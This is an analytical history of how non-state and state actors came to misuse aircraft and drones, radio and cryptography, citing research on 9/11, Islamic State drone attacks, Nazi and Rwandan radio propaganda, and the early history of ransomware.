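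### The attacks of September 11, 2001

On September 11, 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda seized four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania after passengers fought back. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. Although 2001 was by far the deadliest year for hijackings, Our World in Data counts only 11 worldwide, well below the usual 20 to 40. A forecaster who tracked the number of hijackings would have concluded that the threat was declining.

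The September 11 attackers used a method that others had tried before. Japanese pilots flew their planes into American ships in 1944 and 1945. In 1974 an American, Samuel Byck, tried to hijack an airliner and crash it into the White House, but police shot him before it left the gate. The 2001 attackers also did not have to build or buy an aircraft. Airliners like the ones they hijacked cost tens of millions of dollars or more each, while the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks for the US government, estimated that the whole plot cost $400,000 to $500,000. The attackers got within a few metres of the controls by buying tickets, and some of them had learned to fly at ordinary flight schools.

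So access to aircraft mattered more than invention. But access doesn't explain why the attack came in 2001, since passengers had been able to get near the controls of large jets for more than forty years. The missing element was a group with trained pilots who were willing to die. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, studied 1,101 attempted hijackings between 1931 and 2003 on the assumption that hijackers weigh risks against rewards. They acknowledge that the attackers of 2001 seemed largely indifferent to the personal consequences that criminologists usually measure. A long prison sentence may deter a hijacker who wants a ransom, but not one who expects to die. The policy of cooperating with hijackers also helped the attackers, because it was based on decades of experience with people who wanted to survive. The passengers on the fourth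 plane abandoned that policy within about an hour, once they learned by telephone what had happened to the other planes.

### The four-phase adoption curve

A small drone lets an attacker strike from the air without a pilot's skills and without dying. Armed groups wanted such a weapon long before they could get one that worked. *Off the Shelf* (Chávez and Swed, 2020) reports that in 1973 the Jewish Defense League, a militant group in New York, discussed bombing the Soviet mission to the United Nations with a "drone airplane".

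*Terrorists and Technological Innovation* (Gartenstein-Ross, Clarke and Shear, 2020) describes four phases in how violent non-state groups take up a consumer technology. During early adoption, a group tries the technology and does badly. During iteration, companies improve the product for ordinary customers and the group benefits too, though with setbacks. At the breakthrough, the group's success rate rises sharply. During competition, governments and companies develop countermeasures and the group adapts to them. The paper recommends treating a bungled attack as part of a learning process, since officials who dismiss it as a failure may respond too late.

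*Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* (Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones, 2019), a longer study behind the article, dates the phases for drones. Early adoption runs from 1994 to 2005, starting with Aum Shinrikyo's remote-controlled helicopter, which crashed on the second attempt. In 2002, people in Virginia bought remote-control equipment for the Pakistani militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, then complained to the seller that it lost its signal after 200 metres instead of five miles. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, succeeded in flying a drone over Israel in 2004, but Iran had supplied the aircraft and trained the operators.

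The iteration phase lasted until 2014. In its best-known plot, Rezwan Ferdaus, an American physics graduate, planned to attack the Pentagon and the Capitol with model aircraft carrying explosives. The FBI arrested him in 2011 after undercover agents posed as al-Qaeda members. His plan relied on satellite navigation, an advance on earlier plots, but the models he obtained could carry only about an eighth of the weight he had counted on. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues list short range, difficult controls, small payloads and high prices as the obstacles that groups still faced in these years.

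The commercial market made drones cheaper and easier to fly. In January 2013 the Chinese company DJI released the Phantom, a four-rotor drone that beginners could fly straight out of the box. It cost less than $2,000, whereas Libyan rebels in 2011 had received drones priced at $100,000 or more. Worldwide sales of commercial drones rose from 128,000 in 2013 to 1.14 million in 2015. The Islamic State was buying parts to build its own drones in 2014 and switched to complete commercial models in 2015.

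The Islamic State used drones to scout and film before it used them to kill. Several of its early drone bombs failed to explode or went off long after soldiers had captured them. In October 2016, Kurdish fighters in Iraq shot down a drone that then exploded, killing two of them and injuring two French soldiers. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues regard this as the group's first successful armed drone. By the spring of 2017, the group was carrying out 60 to 100 drone attacks a month, according to figures that Chávez and Swed cite. An American general said that 70 drones nearly halted the Iraqi advance on one day of the battle for Mosul. The competition phase came quickly, and by 2018 a research centre at Bard College had counted 155 manufacturers of counter-drone systems.

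### Whether other groups follow the curve

The longer study derives its curve from two cases, drones and the Islamic State's use of social media to direct attacks abroad. In both, armed groups had already succeeded when the researchers studied them. The study says that the pattern is common but not "deterministic", and that groups can fail permanently or succeed immediately. The caveat is fair, but it leaves open how often groups succeed after a failed first attempt.

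A more serious difficulty is that the early drone failures and the later successes mostly belong to different groups. Aum never tried again with a better helicopter, and Ferdaus went to prison. The Islamic State did not need their experience, because it could buy a product that neither of them had been able to get. The main change between 1994 and 2014 was that consumer drones improved. Learning inside one organization better describes the Islamic State's own progress, over two or three years, from useless drone bombs to dozens of small strikes a day.

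The available counts give only a rough idea of how many groups never got past the first phase. Chávez and Swed found 40 groups involved in drone incidents of any kind from 1994 to 2019. Their separate study, *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*, examined 998 armed groups active between 1995 and 2019. Together, the two counts suggest that about 4 percent of armed groups had tried drones at all. The datasets differ, however, and many of the 998 groups may have disbanded before the Phantom went on sale, so the share was probably higher among groups that had a real chance to try drones.

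Among those that did try, many seem to have done very little. *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024) collected 1,122 armed drone attacks by non-state groups from 2006 to 2023 and notes that a substantial number of groups carried out only one or two. Some of these groups had given up, but others had only just started. Those that had just started are censored cases, and counting them as failures would make the curve look worse than it is. Attack records also miss groups whose drones crashed unseen. A failed first attempt is therefore a reason for concern, but we can't put a probability on it from these figures.

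In Chávez and Swed's study of 998 groups, a group's ties to other groups best predicted whether it adopted drones. This makes sense if much of the skill passes from person to person. Such ties also help explain how some groups skip the long series of early failures.

The Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* offers a different model, in which short bursts of rapid change interrupt longer periods of stability. The timing of attacks fits this model fairly well. Haugstvedt records a Hezbollah attack in 2006, in which Israeli jets shot down all three drones, then no attacks for eight years, then a surge in 2017 that came almost entirely from the Islamic State, and an even higher peak in 2023. The two models can both be true, but on the adoption curve the warning sign is a group's botched attack, while if change comes in bursts, a better sign is a new consumer product or a war that trains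 thousands of operators.

### Non-state drones up to 2026

The war in Ukraine has been the second major push for small drones, after the Phantom. Cheap drones that a pilot steers through a live video feed became common there in 2023, and insurgents in West Africa soon had them too. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) traces the spread with data from ACLED, which monitors armed conflicts. In September 2023, JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region, dropped two bombs on a rival militia in Mali, and neither exploded. By mid-November 2026 it had carried out 187 drone attacks. JNIM has so far fit the curve that Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues published before any of this happened, and that timing makes it a better test of the curve than the Islamic State was.

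Mali's Tuareg separatists, now called the Azawad Liberation Front, had a head start. A spokesman said that Ukrainians gave its members a 30-day course in 2023, about ten months before they first used attack drones in battle. Ukraine denies supporting illegal armed groups in the region. Together, JNIM and the separatists have carried out 235 attacks in four countries. The Islamic State's West African branch has carried out only 15 since 2024, even though the wider organization sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to its affiliates in the region.

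Colombia's armed groups adopted drones even faster. ACLED recorded one drone attack there in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry counted none, 61 and 333 for the same years, as The Guardian reports. The ministry's 2025 figure is more than double ACLED's, but both counts rose steeply. In Myanmar, where hundreds of armed groups oppose the military government, drones were rare before the 2021 coup. Four years later the country ranked third worldwide for drone events, behind Ukraine and Russia, according to ACLED.

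ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) counts 469 non-state groups worldwide that used drones in at least one attack over the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. This total is not directly comparable with the 40 groups of 2019, because ACLED includes gangs and small local militias and counts groups with only one attack. But the 58 new users in 2025 outnumber all the groups Chávez and Swed found in 25 years, so counting rules alone probably don't explain the difference.

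Deaths have not risen in proportion. Haugstvedt found an average of 0.79 deaths per attack where the toll was known. Two attacks that also involved missiles account for 200 of the 494 deaths, and without them the average falls to about 0.5. About half of the drones reached their targets. Defenders intercepted 37 percent, up from 21 percent in an earlier version of the data that ended around 2020, as one would expect in a competition phase. Most groups also aimed at soldiers and guarded sites rather than crowds, so the low toll partly reflects their choice of targets, which could change.

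Groups with ties to Iran carried out 54 percent of the attacks Haugstvedt recorded, often with military drones that consumers cannot buy, which matters for any comparison with consumer technology. The Houthi movement in Yemen launched 431 of the attacks, and its record partly reflects Iranian support.

### Dates for crewed aircraft and consumer drones

For crewed aircraft, the date of the first mass harm by a non-state actor is the hardest to settle. A hijacked Malaysian airliner crashed in 1977, killing all 100 people on board, but nobody has established that the hijacker meant it to crash, so the table gives 2001 as the main date. The table leaves out bombs on airliners because the weapon in those cases was an explosive.

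Consumer drones date from 2010, when the French company Parrot demonstrated a ready-to-fly camera drone. Their availability date is 2013 because the Phantom, released that year, was the first model that armed groups found widely useful. The Islamic State, a non-state group, used these drones as weapons before any government did. Iraqi police were dropping grenades from small drones by early 2017, a few months after the Islamic State's first lethal drone attack. Both armies in Ukraine have since killed far more people with small drones than any armed group has.

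Whether non-state groups have caused mass harm with consumer drones depends on how one counts. The Islamic State's 257 attacks would have killed a little over 100 people, mostly in 2017, at Haugstvedt's average of one death for every two attacks. An explosion at a Ukrainian arms depot, also in 2017, caused $1 billion in damage according to Chávez and Swed, who attribute it to a drone flown by Russian-backed separatists. But accounts of the cause differ, and the separatists may have been acting for the Russian state.

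| | Crewed aircraft | Consumer drones |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration date | 1903 | 2010 |
| Availability date | About 1909 | 2013 |
| First harmful use by a state | 1911 (8 years; about 2 from availability) | By early 2017 (7 years; 4 from availability) |
| First harmful use by a non-state actor | 1921, if the Blair Mountain force counts (18 years); otherwise 1926 (23 years; about 17 from availability) | 2016 (6 years; 3 from availability) |
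| First mass harm by a state | 1916 (13 years) | By 2023, in Ukraine (13 years; 10 from availability) |
| First mass harm by a non-state actor | 2001 (98 years; about 92 from availability) | Possibly 2017 (7 years; 4 from availability) |

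## Radio jamming, propaganda and incitement

A radio signal, unlike a grenade dropped from an aeroplane, harms people only through what somebody does after hearing it, or fails to do because the message never got through. This makes radio's harms harder to date than those of dynamite or aircraft, and much harder to count, a problem that AI-made propaganda shares. Researchers have studied one Rwandan radio station for years and still disagree about whether it drew tens of thousands of people into a genocide or hardly changed how many took part.

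### Early interference

Guglielmo Marconi brought his wireless telegraph from Italy to England in 1896 and applied for a patent that year. According to the Museum of the History of Science's *Marconi arrives*, he tried it out for the Navy, the Army and the Post Office before the public saw it at a London lecture in December.

By 1903 Marconi's supporters were saying that nobody could interfere with his wireless messages. That June, Professor Ambrose Fleming was lecturing on the system at the Royal Institution in London, and the audience was waiting for a message from Marconi in Cornwall. Before it arrived, the receiver printed the word "rats" repeatedly, then a rude limerick about a young man from Italy. Hackaday's *Origin Of Wireless Security* (2017) identifies the sender as Nevil Maskelyne, a magician and inventor who managed a rival wireless company and had fought Marconi over patents.

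Fleming complained publicly of a "cowardly and concealed attempt to spoil the demonstration". Maskelyne admitted his part, but said he could easily have wrecked the demonstration and had let it go ahead. An August 1903 newspaper in the New Zealand archive Papers Past reports both men's letters.

*History's first public hack* describes the prank as the first recorded act of public hacking, but it is doubtful that it was also radio's first harmful use. Unlike Gavotti, who meant his grenades to hurt someone, Maskelyne meant to embarrass a competitor, and in doing so he told Marconi's customers something they needed to know. The best argument for counting the prank is that it damaged Marconi's reputation, which can cause a business real losses. But if embarrassing a rival counts as harm, nearly every technology has a first harmful use within a few years, and the date is no longer informative.

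Navies were interfering with each other's signals within a year. In April 1904, during the Russo-Japanese War, Japanese cruisers shelled the Russian base at Port Arthur from where their gunners could not see the harbour. Another ship watched where the shells fell and corrected their aim by wireless. Russian operators heard the signals and drowned them out with their own transmitters, and the shelling did little damage. The Japanese use of radio to direct the shelling was more harmful than the jamming, which protected people, though histories usually emphasise the jamming.

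Radio also helped in a far deadlier battle in May 1905, when a Japanese patrol ship sighted the Russian fleet near Tsushima and reported it by wireless. More than 4,000 Russian sailors died in the fighting that followed. If a message that helps one fleet find another counts as misuse, radio contributed to mass harm only nine years after Marconi applied for his patent. That is a generous count, since guns killed the sailors and the Japanese might have found the fleet without the message.

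### Nazi broadcasts

Regular public broadcasting began around 1920 and let governments and parties speak to millions of people at home. It is hard to tell how much the broadcasts persuaded people, because listeners who tune in to a party's speeches often support it already. Researchers therefore look for differences in reception that listeners did not choose, such as those caused by hills or distance from a transmitter.

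*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas with better and worse access to radio, measured partly by signal strength. It used radio subscription records to check that a stronger signal brought more listeners. While the Weimar government broadcast its own political news, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in areas with access to radio. Adolf Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933, and his party gained the use of the stations five weeks before the last competitive election. In that campaign, radio helped the Nazis instead.

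The reversal is the strongest part of the evidence. An unmeasured difference between areas with good reception and other areas could explain the result only if that difference changed direction just as the stations changed hands.

How much radio contributed to Hitler's rise is much less certain. The Nazi share of the national vote went from 33 percent in November 1932 to 44 percent in March 1933. Between the two elections, the Reichstag burned down, the government arrested thousands of communists, and Nazi paramilitaries terrorized opponents. A comparison between areas can't measure the effects of things that influenced the whole country at once, including speeches that people without radios read in the newspaper.

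Once the Nazis were in power, their broadcasts also led listeners to denounce Jews to the authorities and to send antisemitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer*. This happened mainly where antisemitism had long been strong, and the broadcasts had the opposite effect where it had been weak. Because the effect depended on the audience, it is risky to infer the effect of propaganda from its content.

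### Incitement in Rwanda

The Rwandan genocide began in April 1994, after attackers shot down the plane carrying President Juvénal Habyarimana. Hardliners from the Hutu majority took over the government and set out to exterminate the Tutsi minority. They killed at least 500,000 Tutsis before Tutsi-led rebels defeated them in July.

Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) went on the air in July 1993 and quickly became Rwanda's most popular station. It broadcast pop music, gossip and phone-in shows along with verbal attacks on Tutsis. During the genocide, its presenters called for Tutsis to be exterminated and sometimes told listeners where to find particular people.

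In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated how much violence the broadcasts added by comparing villages with different radio reception. He used the position and power of RTLM's two transmitters to calculate what share of each of 1,065 villages could receive the station. He compared villages within the same commune, a local administrative district, and adjusted for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception depended largely on whether a hilltop happened to block the signal. He measured participation by the number of people prosecuted in each village's local court after the genocide, about 510,000 nationwide.

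Full RTLM coverage of a village was associated with 62 to 69 percent more prosecutions than no coverage. Few villages had close to full coverage, so the national effect was smaller. He estimates that the station caused 9.9 percent of all participation, or about 51,000 participants, and 29 percent of organized militia violence. If deaths were proportional to prosecutions, an assumption he calls speculative, the station caused about 50,000 deaths.

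Most of the effect on militia violence came from radio reception in neighbouring villages. Militia violence rose in places within ten kilometres of good reception, even if they had little reception themselves, perhaps because listeners went there to recruit or to attack. The 95 percent confidence interval for this effect on neighbours extends down to about a quarter of the central estimate, so the true share of militia violence attributable to the broadcasts could be well below 29 percent.

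Yanagizawa-Drott also tested the signal coverage of the state-run Radio Rwanda, which broadcast much less extreme material, and found no significant effect on violence. This makes it less likely that villages with good reception were simply more violent places. In a household survey from 1999 and 2000, women reported more deaths among their children where RTLM's signal had been better. The survey is a useful check on the court records, which may have missed many killers in villages where few witnesses survived.

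### Interviews and reanalyses

The political scientist Scott Straus had already challenged the popular idea that RTLM drove the genocide. His *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, a condensed version of a 2007 article, draws on a survey of 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed. About 85 percent of those who answered said radio had not led them to take part, and none named it as the main reason. Most said a local official or a group of violent men had visited and recruited them face to face.

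Timing also counts against a dominant role for radio. Most of the killing took place by early May, while the most extreme surviving broadcasts date from mid-May onward. But the record is thin, with transcripts of only four broadcasts known to come from the first month. Straus concluded that RTLM had "marginal and conditional" effects, mainly encouraging hardliners and showing who was in charge, and he still held that view in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019).

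The two accounts are closer than they first appear, and much of their disagreement is over whether to call a tenth of the participation in a genocide marginal. About 15 percent of the men who answered Straus's question said that radio had led them to take part, which is no lower than Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate for the whole country. A man recruited by a neighbour could also truthfully say that radio had not influenced him, even if a broadcast had prompted the neighbour to act. Yanagizawa-Drott cites Straus's interviews to explain how violence spread between villages.

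Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, raises a more technical objection to the estimate, arguing that reception in a village is a poor measure of who listened. Danning, who worked for the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education, an American free-speech organization, points out that about 34 percent of Rwandan households owned a radio, although by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only about 20 percent of the population had reception. People carried radios to work or listened in bars. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then came down and told people what he had heard.

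Danning then tested whether reception helps predict which of two villages had more prosecutions. The statistical model was right 64.4 percent of the time with reception included and 64.5 percent without it. This is a reason not to rely on the exact figures, but it doesn't show that RTLM had no effect, because a modest cause can add almost nothing to a prediction. If people in villages with poor reception heard the broadcasts anyway, comparing villages might even understate the station's effect.

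Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton (2024) have since used new data on RTLM's coverage and found that violence was more likely to start immediately in areas the station reached. They found no significant link between coverage and the number of people who took part. These results conflict with both earlier studies. Straus had found that early violence did not match RTLM's range, but he had to guess at that range. Yanagizawa-Drott used government data that listed the transmitter on Mount Muhe at 1,000 watts, but a radio technician had testified to the UN tribunal for Rwanda that it was weaker than the 100-watt one in the capital, Kigali.

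Interviews can show how recruiters worked, but not how many of them would have stayed at home without the broadcasts. Comparing villages gives better evidence on that question, though the answer seems to depend on how researchers measure coverage and participation. Village comparisons can't show what would have happened without the coup, the militias or the civil war, because those affected the whole country. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* makes the related point that an estimate like Yanagizawa-Drott's can't refute Straus's claim that radio mattered only as part of a wider campaign of violence. The evidence for an earlier start to the killing now looks stronger than the evidence for the figure of 51,000 participants.

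### Licences and control of transmitters

In Germany and Rwanda, the people who used radio for harm ran the government or were close to those who did, partly because of how states regulated the medium. A broadcasting station needs a powerful transmitter and must stay on a known frequency to reach an audience, so the authorities can find an illegal station much more easily than a stick of dynamite. Britain required a licence for wireless equipment from 1904, the year after Maskelyne's prank. The United States began licensing private transmitters in 1912, after its navy complained that amateurs were interfering with its signals.

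Licensing kept most private individuals off the air, but it could not restrain the governments that issued the licences. It also helped them, because whoever took power inherited a large audience with few competing stations. Hitler, for example, took over an existing network and its listeners. In Rwanda, RTLM was formally private, but it shared staff and equipment with Radio Rwanda, and one of its founders had run the agency that regulated the media. The information minister, Faustin Rucogoza, objected to its broadcasts before the genocide. Soldiers killed him on April 7, 1994, and the station became in effect the voice of the new government. RTLM therefore counts as a state actor during the genocide, although its first months on the air are harder to classify.

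Armed groups could get around licensing if they held territory or had help from abroad. The rebels who defeated the Rwandan government had their own station, Radio Muhabura. In April 2014, rebels captured the town of Bentiu in South Sudan and killed hundreds of civilians. The UN mission there reported that some of the rebels used the local radio station to urge violence against particular ethnic groups. Nobody has established how many deaths, if any, the broadcasts caused.

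When a government is behind the broadcasts, outsiders can still jam them. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, asked other countries to jam RTLM. The US Defense Department put the cost at about $4 million. Opponents argued that jamming would violate Rwanda's sovereignty and freedom of speech, and American officials decided against it. Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate suggests that jamming could have prevented a lot of violence. But most of the killing was over by early May, so jamming would have had to begin within days to have much effect, especially if the broadcasts mattered most at the start.

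### Dates for radio

The table separates signalling from broadcasting because they did harm in different ways. Signalling became available to the public around 1906, when an American shop advertised a complete wireless set for less than ten dollars. The table leaves out bombs set off by radio because the explosive did the damage. Several cells have no firm date because nobody has separated the effect of the radio from that of the people using it. For example, a rebel army with field radios may have caused mass harm, but it would probably have done so without them.

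| | Radio signalling | Broadcasting |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration date | 1896 | About 1920 |
| Availability date | About 1906 | About 1920, under licence |
| First harmful use by a state | 1904 (8 years) | By 1933 (13 years) |
| First harmful use by a non-state actor | 1903, if Maskelyne's prank counts (7 years); otherwise no firm date | No firm date |
| First mass harm by a state | 1905, if guiding a fleet counts (9 years); otherwise no firm date | 1994, if the estimate for RTLM is roughly right (74 years) |
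| First mass harm by a non-state actor | No firm date | Possibly 2014 (94 years); otherwise none established by December 2026 (at least 106 years) |

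## Cryptography used for concealment and extortion

Criminals have misused modern cryptography mainly to hide evidence and to lock other people's files for ransom. They were hiding evidence within four years of the release of the first popular free encryption program. Two researchers described the ransom scheme in print in 1996, but it took until after 2013 to become a large criminal business.

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, because the same key encrypted and decrypted the text. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a method that avoids this by giving each person a pair of mathematically linked keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA,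 the first practical public-key encryption system. Its security depends on how hard it is to find the two large prime numbers multiplied to make the public key. Public-key encryption is slow, so most programs encrypt the message with an ordinary random key and use the public key only to encrypt that key. British government mathematicians had found much the same methods a few years earlier but kept them secret.

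### Hiding evidence

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong encryption for email and files. The US government restricted exports of strong encryption but not of printed books, so volunteers scanned a printed copy of a later version's source code and put the program on a server in Norway.

By 1995 police were finding encrypted files in serious cases. Aum Shinrikyo had encrypted its records with RSA, and Japanese investigators could read them only because they found the key on a floppy disk. Ramzi Yousef, who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, kept encrypted files on his laptop about a plan to blow up eleven American airliners. The FBI decrypted them. Concealment fits the definition of misuse loosely, since most of the harm comes from the crime the encryption hides.

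*Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Denning and Baugh, 1997) gave the first serious estimate of how often this happened. Dorothy Denning was a computer scientist at Georgetown University, and William Baugh was a former assistant director of the FBI. In late February 1997 they began emailing a questionnaire to two mailing lists, one for investigators of high-tech crime and one for intelligence specialists, and to other people in law enforcement, some of whom forwarded it. They also questioned investigators at an FBI conference. They didn't try to survey every agency, and people who had struggled with encryption were probably more likely to reply.

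Denning and Baugh relied on figures from the FBI team that examined seized computers. The team estimated that it had found encryption in 5 to 6 percent of 2,000 cases in 1996, or a little over 100. Denning and Baugh applied the 5 percent figure to a rough estimate of all computer forensics cases, which gave 250 to 500 cases with encryption in the United States and 500 to 1,000 worldwide. They estimated that the number was growing by 50 to 100 percent a year.

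Encryption had not stopped most of the investigations they heard about. Suspects gave up their keys, or police found a key on a disk, guessed a password or exploited a weakness elsewhere in the software. In other cases investigators had enough evidence without the encrypted files. But encryption did stop a few investigations, including two into thefts of intellectual property and one into counterfeiting, and it delayed others by months or years.

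Most investigators had not yet seen much encryption among large organized crime groups. Denning and Baugh (1999), in *Hiding Crimes in Cyberspace*, quote a Dallas detective who had encountered it only once in ten years of drug cases. The big dealers in his cases evaded wiretaps by switching cloned phones, which was easier than using encryption.

### What the forecast implied for 2007

Denning and Baugh did not project their figures as far as 2007. At their growth rates, 500 cases increasing by 50 percent a year would become about 43,000 after eleven years, and 1,000 cases doubling every year would become about two million. The starting estimates differ by a factor of two and the results by a factor of 47, so the forecast is of little use for any year that far ahead. Even the lower result is more than twice the 10,000 to 20,000 computer forensics cases of every kind that their method implied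 worldwide for 1996.

The first check on the trend was inconclusive. Between April and December 1998, the FBI's forensics team received 299 case reports, of which 12, or 4 percent, mentioned encryption. Denning and Baugh suggested that the 1996 estimate had been too high, that the early reports were unrepresentative, or that more criminals without the skill to encrypt were now using computers. If the last explanation is right, the number of encrypted cases could still have been rising quickly while their share stayed flat. There seems to be no worldwide count of seized files for 2007 against which to check the forecast directly.

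The longest series of figures covers wiretaps that American courts authorize in criminal cases. These wiretaps intercept live communications, whereas Denning and Baugh counted stored data. The courts have tracked encryption in wiretaps since 2000. *Government wiretaps foiled by encryption for the first time* reports that investigators encountered encryption 109 times through 2011 and got past it every time. The 2014 and 2015 figures come from The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) and cover only state wiretaps. The latest figures come from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* and the previous edition.

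| Period | Wiretaps that met encryption | Of these, not deciphered |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2011 | 109 in total | 0 |
| 2014 (state only) | 22 | – |
| 2015 (state only) | 7 | – |
| 2024 | 608 | 533 |
| 2025 | 525 | 486 |

In 1997 the FBI's director testified that encryption had defeated 12 intercepts the year before. A forecast that this number would grow by 50 percent a year would have put it above 1,000 by 2007. For intercepts, that would have been far too high, because the courts counted about nine encrypted wiretaps a year in that period, and encryption defeated investigators in none of them.

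By 2025, however, investigators encountered encryption in 30 percent of the 1,735 authorized wiretaps, or 37 percent excluding the 329 for which prosecutors filed no report. The main reason is probably that technology companies began to encrypt everyone's messages by default, as WhatsApp did by 2016. Denning and Baugh had expected this, and told the Senate that encryption built into popular products would matter more than separate programs such as PGP, because many criminals would use whatever came with the machine.

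The wiretap figures may understate the problem. In The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015), FBI official Amy Hess argues that agents who expect a suspect to use encryption don't apply for a wiretap. Authorized wiretaps fell by 58 percent between 2015 and 2025, which fits her explanation, although the Administrative Office attributes part of the latest drop to a cleared backlog at one agency and to government shutdowns. Prosecutors also interpret the reporting form differently, according to a 2021 Federal Judicial Center study quoted by the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder.

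It's also unclear how much an unreadable wiretap matters to a case. Arrests from wiretaps rose by 3 percent in 2025, although the number of wiretaps fell by 24 percent and investigators could not decipher most of the encrypted ones.

### Early extortion

In 1989 Joseph Popp, an evolutionary biologist who worked for the World Health Organization, mailed about 20,000 floppy disks that supposedly contained information about AIDS. Once installed, the program on the disks scrambled the names of the computer's files and displayed a demand for money. According to TechTarget's *The history and evolution of ransomware attacks*, victims were told to mail $189 to a post office box in Panama, and Popp probably earned little. The program used the same key to scramble and restore the names, and specialists extracted that key from its code. Police arrested Popp, but he was unfit to stand trial.

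Adam Young and Moti Yung, then at Columbia University, saw that public-key encryption would remove this weakness. The attacker would put only the public key into the malicious software and keep the private key. An analyst could then take the program apart without finding a way to unlock the files. The software would also encrypt each victim's files with a different random key, so a victim who paid could not unlock anyone else's. In their 1996 paper, they proposed that the attacker collect the ransom in electronic money.

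Young and Yung (2017), in *Cryptovirology*, recall that the audience found the idea clever and "somewhat vulgar". Over the following years, some critics told them that a criminal would gain no more from the attack than from deleting the hard drive. Others said no victim would ever pay, which was a reasonable opinion at the time. Denning and Baugh knew of a few company insiders who had encrypted their employers' data and demanded money for the key, but of none who had succeeded.

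The first attacks on the public with this kind of software appeared in Russia around 2004. Attackers used a program called Gpcode to encrypt people's files and demanded a ransom of no more than about $70. Its early versions used home-made encryption, which the Russian security company Kaspersky broke within days. According to Adaptive Security's *GPcode ransomware*, the program switched to RSA in January 2006. This is the earliest well-documented case of public-key extortion, and it came ten years after Young and Yung's paper.

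The switch to RSA didn't succeed at first because the keys were far too short. By June 2006 the author had raised the length to 660 bits. Breaking such a key would have taken a computer of the time 30 years, according to Altospam's *Anti-virus and shallot race*, but Kaspersky broke it by a method it kept secret. In June 2008 a version with a 1,024-bit key appeared, and Virus Bulletin's *File encryption blackmail scam returns* (2008) reported that nobody had yet broken it. Even so, the technique wasn't widely copied. According to Kaspersky's *The ransomware saga*, the most common extortion software from 2007 to 2010 was a cruder kind that locked the victim's screen without encrypting anything.

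### Payment, anonymity and criminal markets

Anja Shortland, a professor of political economy at King's College London, argues in Open Forum's *Your money or your digital life* that large-scale extortion needed a means of communication that police would find hard to monitor and a way to collect payment outside financial regulation, neither of which existed in 1996. Tor, a network that hides who is talking to whom, provided the means of communication from 2004. Bitcoin, the first successful cryptocurrency, provided the way to collect payment after its launch in 2009.

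Before Bitcoin, criminals tried other ways to get paid. eWeek's *Trojan Holds Files for Ransom* describes a program called Cryzip that demanded $300 through e-gold, an online currency. But a company ran e-gold and kept records of its accounts, and US prosecutors charged its operators in 2007. Bitcoin has no operator that a court can order to freeze an account, and no bank can reverse a payment. It also works the same way across borders, so a gang in Russia could collect from a hospital in California.

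Bitcoin is less anonymous than its reputation suggests, because every payment appears in a public ledger that analysts can use to add up the ransoms. Gangs have kept using it. FinCEN, the US Treasury agency that collects reports of suspicious payments, found in *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) that Bitcoin accounted for 97 percent of the ransom transactions that financial institutions reported. Monero, a currency designed to be harder to trace, appeared in only 2 percent of the reports. Criminals seem to have cared more about a payment that victims could make easily and nobody could cancel than about perfect secrecy.

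Ransomware, the usual name for such extortion software, took off with CryptoLocker in September 2013. Its Russia-based developers infected hundreds of thousands of computers and found that many victims would pay a small sum to recover their files. Victims could pay with prepaid vouchers or bitcoin. Shortland points out that Bitcoin cash machines began to appear in North American cities that year, which would help explain the timing if victims needed an easy way to buy the currency.

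In *Beyond the Hype*, published in August 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl put less weight on any single technology. They note that the attacks of the late 2010s relied on methods that bank thieves had used for nearly a decade. They attribute the rise of ransomware to six changes, one of which is cryptocurrency. The other five concern how criminals organized themselves. Gangs switched from targeting individuals to targeting companies that could pay more, and had people run each attack by hand. They also divided the work among specialists, copied the structure of ordinary businesses and built up brand names so that victims would trust them to restore the files.

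This is a good objection to the simple account that Bitcoin created ransomware. It explains why revenue kept growing long after payment had become easy, but it explains less well why gangs had not made the same changes in 2006. Those changes in organization probably depended on Bitcoin, because specialists who have never met need a way to pay one another, and a company can't send a large sum to a stranger abroad without attracting its bank's attention.

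### Ransom payments up to 2026

From about 2018, gangs such as Ryuk targeted rich companies and negotiated with each one individually. Companies responded with better backups, the defence Young and Yung had recommended from the start. In 2019 gangs began copying sensitive files before encrypting them and threatening to publish them, which put pressure even on victims who could restore their systems.

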